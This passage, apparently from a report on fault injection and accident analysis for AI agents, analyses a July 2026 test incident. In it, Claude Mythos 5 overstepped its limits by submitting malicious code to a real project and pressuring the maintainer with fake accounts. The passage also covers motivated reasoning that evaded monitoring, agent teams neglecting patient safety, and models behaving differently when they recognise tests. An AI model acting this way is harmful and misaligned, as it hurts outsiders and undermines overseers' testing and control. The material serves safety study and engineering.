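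A bypassed guardrail, where a safety check approves a request it should block, was among DeepSeek-V4-Pro's top three guesses in only one of 25 cases. Comparing the run with a fault-free one didn't help the models that did so. According to the paper, the inputs were benign, so the check approved them in the normal run too. If so, the fault had no effect for the models to find. But elsewhere the paper describes the requests as violating the policy, so it is unclear how much this result reflects the models' ability to find faults.

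### Mistakes that didn't matter

Finding an error in the record of a failed run doesn't establish that the error caused the failure. In *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026), a language model found local errors in 75.2% of failed multi-agent runs, but also in 54.3% of successful ones. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) adds that some failed runs have several plausible points of failure, so labelling just one of them can be arbitrary.

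One way to test whether a suspected mistake caused a failure is to correct it and rerun the remaining steps. Huang, Narechania and Sinha did this with a control, in which they restarted the run from the same point but changed nothing. In one group of agents that solved mathematics problems, 49.4% of failed runs succeeded after a correction and 42.1% succeeded without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For MetaGPT, a simulated software company, the figures were 47.2% and 1.0%, so the corrections clearly helped. Without the control, the corrections would have seemed about equally effective in both systems.

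### How many runs are enough

Ordinary tests assume that the same input gives the same result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares agent tests to flaky tests, which pass once and fail the next time with no change to the software. Setting the model's temperature, which controls its deliberate randomness, to zero doesn't solve this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found as much variation at temperature zero as at the usual settings.

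One pair of runs at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The agents went on to search different places, and only one solved the task. If a fault had been injected into one of the runs, an engineer might have blamed it for the difference.

The number of runs needed to detect a fault's effect is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

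Here n is the number of runs in each condition, p is the success rate without the fault and q is the rate with it. The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and a 20% chance of missing a real one. Kraishan's figure of 63.3% for agreement between two fault-free runs can serve as p:

| Rate with the fault (q) | Drop in percentage points | Runs needed in each condition |
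|---|---|---|
| 39.9% (a tool disappears) | 23.4 | 68 |
| 53.3% | 10 | about 380 |
| 58.3% | 5 | about 1,490 |
| 60.4% (a tool returns a wrong value) | 2.9 | about 4,400 |

Only one of Kraishan's four faults, the missing tool, clearly affected the final state. The experiment had 374 usable runs with wrong values, so it could not have reliably detected a three-point drop. Those runs also came from only 24 tasks, and repeating a task adds less evidence than running a new one.

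Using the same tasks in both conditions helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of two points between agents typically takes nine passes through their 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per agent. For an agent that solves about a third of the tasks, the formula above gives roughly 9,000. Iannillo and colleagues also used matched tasks and had the judge score each run five times, which reduces noise from the judge but not from the agent.

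Matching doesn't make conclusions about individual tasks reliable. For each task, Rubey and colleagues made 8–13 runs without a fault and 15–25 with one. With ten runs without a fault, twenty with one, and a normal success rate of 63.3%, a comparison would reliably detect only a drop of nearly 50 percentage points or more on a single task. Their design can estimate the average effect across tasks, but it would usually miss a task on which the fault causes a moderate increase in failures.

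The count must also exclude runs that don't bear on the claim. Suppose a company wants 68 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro sees the unchanged reservation before first use. This happened in none of the model's 30 runs, and He and colleagues put the upper end of the 95% interval at 11%. Even at that rate, the company would need more than 600 runs to get 68. Putting the reservation into the model's input before its first reply would require fewer runs. That would test whether the model uses the evidence, and a separate test could measure how often the model looks for it.

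## Harmful behaviour when no component has failed

Unlike the experiments described so far, a test in July 2026 involved no injected faults, yet AI agents took harmful actions against real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into computer systems.

### The July 2026 incident

The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment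 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

UK AISI ran the task 122 times and found unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic counts nine of these among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which leaves one among the 79 runs with other models. Security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

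The internet connection and the agents' tools apparently worked, but the task was faulty. The news site Cyber Daily reports that the institute had misconfigured it, leaving no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent given an unsolvable task normally just fails. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* adds that in some cases the agent tried the harmful route immediately, even though it had instructions for the intended one.

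Whether the model itself failed depends on its specification. The institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It had not told them not to manipulate people either, because it assumed that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, didn't need to be told.

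### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines whether better information would have stopped the attack. During a long run, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. In separate trials, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

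The original summary contained words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was simulated, so the researchers replaced them with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

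A direct prohibition worked much better. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range is far too high for an agent with internet access. The prohibition might work better in the user's instructions, where it would normally appear. The replay started when the model was about to act, so it tested whether Mythos 5 would abandon a plan, which may be harder than not forming one.

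Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. This result depended partly on which question the researchers asked, because only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack with poor arguments. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence, though the date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded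 finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training data. The pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and may have been less likely to notice weak arguments for that conclusion.

### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment on separately written programs, has a theory of accidents that fits this case better than a search for a broken part. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control among components that each work as designed.

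One incident can't show how most accidents happen, but an accident can occur even when every agent follows its own rules. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, describe service agents that each give a customer a permitted credit and together exceed the company's limit. Suppose two agents may each give €50, but the company allows only €80 per customer. If both give the full amount, the customer receives €100 although neither agent has broken its own rule. One could call the lack of a running total across agents a design fault, but an analyst who examined one agent at a time would probably miss it.

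Leveson's method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), looks for such problems in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.
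4. Look for the causes of each unsafe control action, such as a controller's false belief about the thing it controls.

Engineers then turn each unsafe control action into a constraint that the design must enforce.

### STPA applied to the July test

The loss is harm to people outside the test, and the hazard is that a model under test can change systems that the institute does not own. In the control structure, the institute's staff choose the task, instructions and access, and can stop a run. They get feedback from logs and network alerts. The model controls the tools and receives their output. Anthropic influences the model through training, and the maintainer decides which code enters the project.

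| Type of unsafe control action | Example from the July test |
|---|---|
| omitted | staff did not tell the models to avoid the internet or manipulating people |
| taken when unsafe | Mythos 5 submitted code to an outside project |
| wrong time or order | staff intervened only after agents had acted against outsiders |
| too long or too short | agents kept their internet access while working on a task with no apparent solution |

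Two false beliefs help explain these actions. Staff thought alignment training made some instructions unnecessary, and Mythos 5 treated a real person as part of the exercise. The summaries could also have reinforced the model's mistake by presenting its guess as fact. But Mythos 5 still attacked in replays where the researchers had corrected the wording, so the summaries can't be the only cause.

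The most useful constraint is that a model under test must be unable to change anything outside the test environment. UK AISI now similarly holds that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Engineers can test network blocks and database permissions by trying to get past them.

A component FMEA would have had rows for a lost internet connection, a tool that returns an error and a task without a solution. The task did have no solution, but the obvious effect of that fault is a wasted run, so analysts would have given it a low severity score. The harm required a working internet connection, which the FMEA would not have included because it lists only faults.

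An STPA table is easy to fill in after an accident, and this one doesn't show that the institute would have thought of the same entries beforehand. The method also takes a lot of work. When Tetteh and colleagues used language models to carry out STPA, the analyses listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, and engineers would still have to judge which ones mattered.

### Adding the missing row

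A defender of FMEA could fairly reply that the team only had to list "takes an unauthorised action" as a failure mode of the model. That row would have drawn attention to the open internet connection, because the severity of this failure, like that of deceptive alignment, depends mainly on what the model can reach.

However, the row does not define "unauthorised". The institute had opened the internet connection on purpose, and an engineer would have to decide which uses were acceptable before anyone could write a test.

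The occurrence score would also be misleading, because the rate depends on the model and its instructions. In the replays, adding one section to the instructions cut attacks from 25 in 25 runs to 3. The row doesn't show that this would work better than adding 16 facts about the victim, and an engineer who wrote "model misunderstands the situation" in the causes column would probably have tried the facts first. Functional insufficiency, the car standard's term for a part that isn't good enough for its situation, is also an incomplete explanation, because Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked.

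This behaviour is also hard to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that its monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Watching network traffic might therefore merit a better detection score than reading only the model's reasoning, which would merit a poor one.

### Diffusion of responsibility

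Harm can also go uncorrected because every agent leaves the correction to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

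(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one the agents sacrificed. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

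The coding agents tended to stay within their assigned parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they found it. In STPA terms, the team omitted a control action, a test of the whole system.

The table shows how much each change improved the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of the gain the researchers could explain statistically by more testing, discovery and fixing:

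| Change from the ordinary team | Gain in percentage points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| single agent | 24 | 84% |
| group chat | 13 (could be chance) | 74% |
| safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| safety document written by the manager | 15 | 6% |
| safety document and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. The document hardly affected testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it worked by making agents more cautious within their own parts. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

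The 84% figure is less certain than the benefit of the safety lead, which comes from a direct comparison. A language model labelled the agents' behaviour and could see each run's final result, which could have influenced the labels even though the model had to quote evidence. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The researchers tested only Claude models.

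A shop that divides refunds among three agents could make one of them responsible for the final outcome and let it stop a payment. But if that agent uses the same model as the others, it may make the same mistakes, so the shop would still need the approval check.

### When the model recognises the test

To find out how common attacks like the one in July were, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, with two to five runs of each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason its reasoning gave in runs where it did not:

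| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
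| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |

The rate fell in Claude models released after Mythos 5 but rose across the three OpenAI models. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because the model might attack more often when attacking is easier.

The newer Claude models also noted much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. The results can't settle this, because either one would reduce attacks in the test. If recognition explains the improvement, it may not carry over to real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

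Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test runs. If it attacks at a rate b when it recognises the test and a when it does not, then

measured rate = r × b + (1 − r) × a

Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in about one of 300 runs, a measured rate of 0.3%. If it recognised 90% of the runs as tests and never attacked in those, its attack rate in the remaining runs (a) would be about 3%. If it recognised 99%, a would be about 33%. Both recognition rates (r) are invented, and a single attack is very little to calculate from, but the example shows that the attack rate in service could be much higher than the measured rate.

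Counting how often the model mentions a test doesn't give a reliable value for r. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test on its own in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. It may have recognised some tests without mentioning them, or the question may have given it the idea.

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, which breaks fault injection's assumption that a part behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Many methods for testing agents fabricate tool replies, and a model may notice. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%. An agent that recognises a false delivery date as part of a test might check it more carefully than it would check a real mistake.

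Recognising a simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack more freely if it thinks its targets aren't real. A model that suspects an alignment test may instead hold back, so engineers can't correct for recognition by always raising the measured rate of harmful behaviour. Models can still recognise a simulation built from a record of real events. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the July replays because it recognised the simulation too often.

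They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible because models can be wrong about whether they are in one. Mythos 5 mistook a real maintainer for a simulated one, and in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation.
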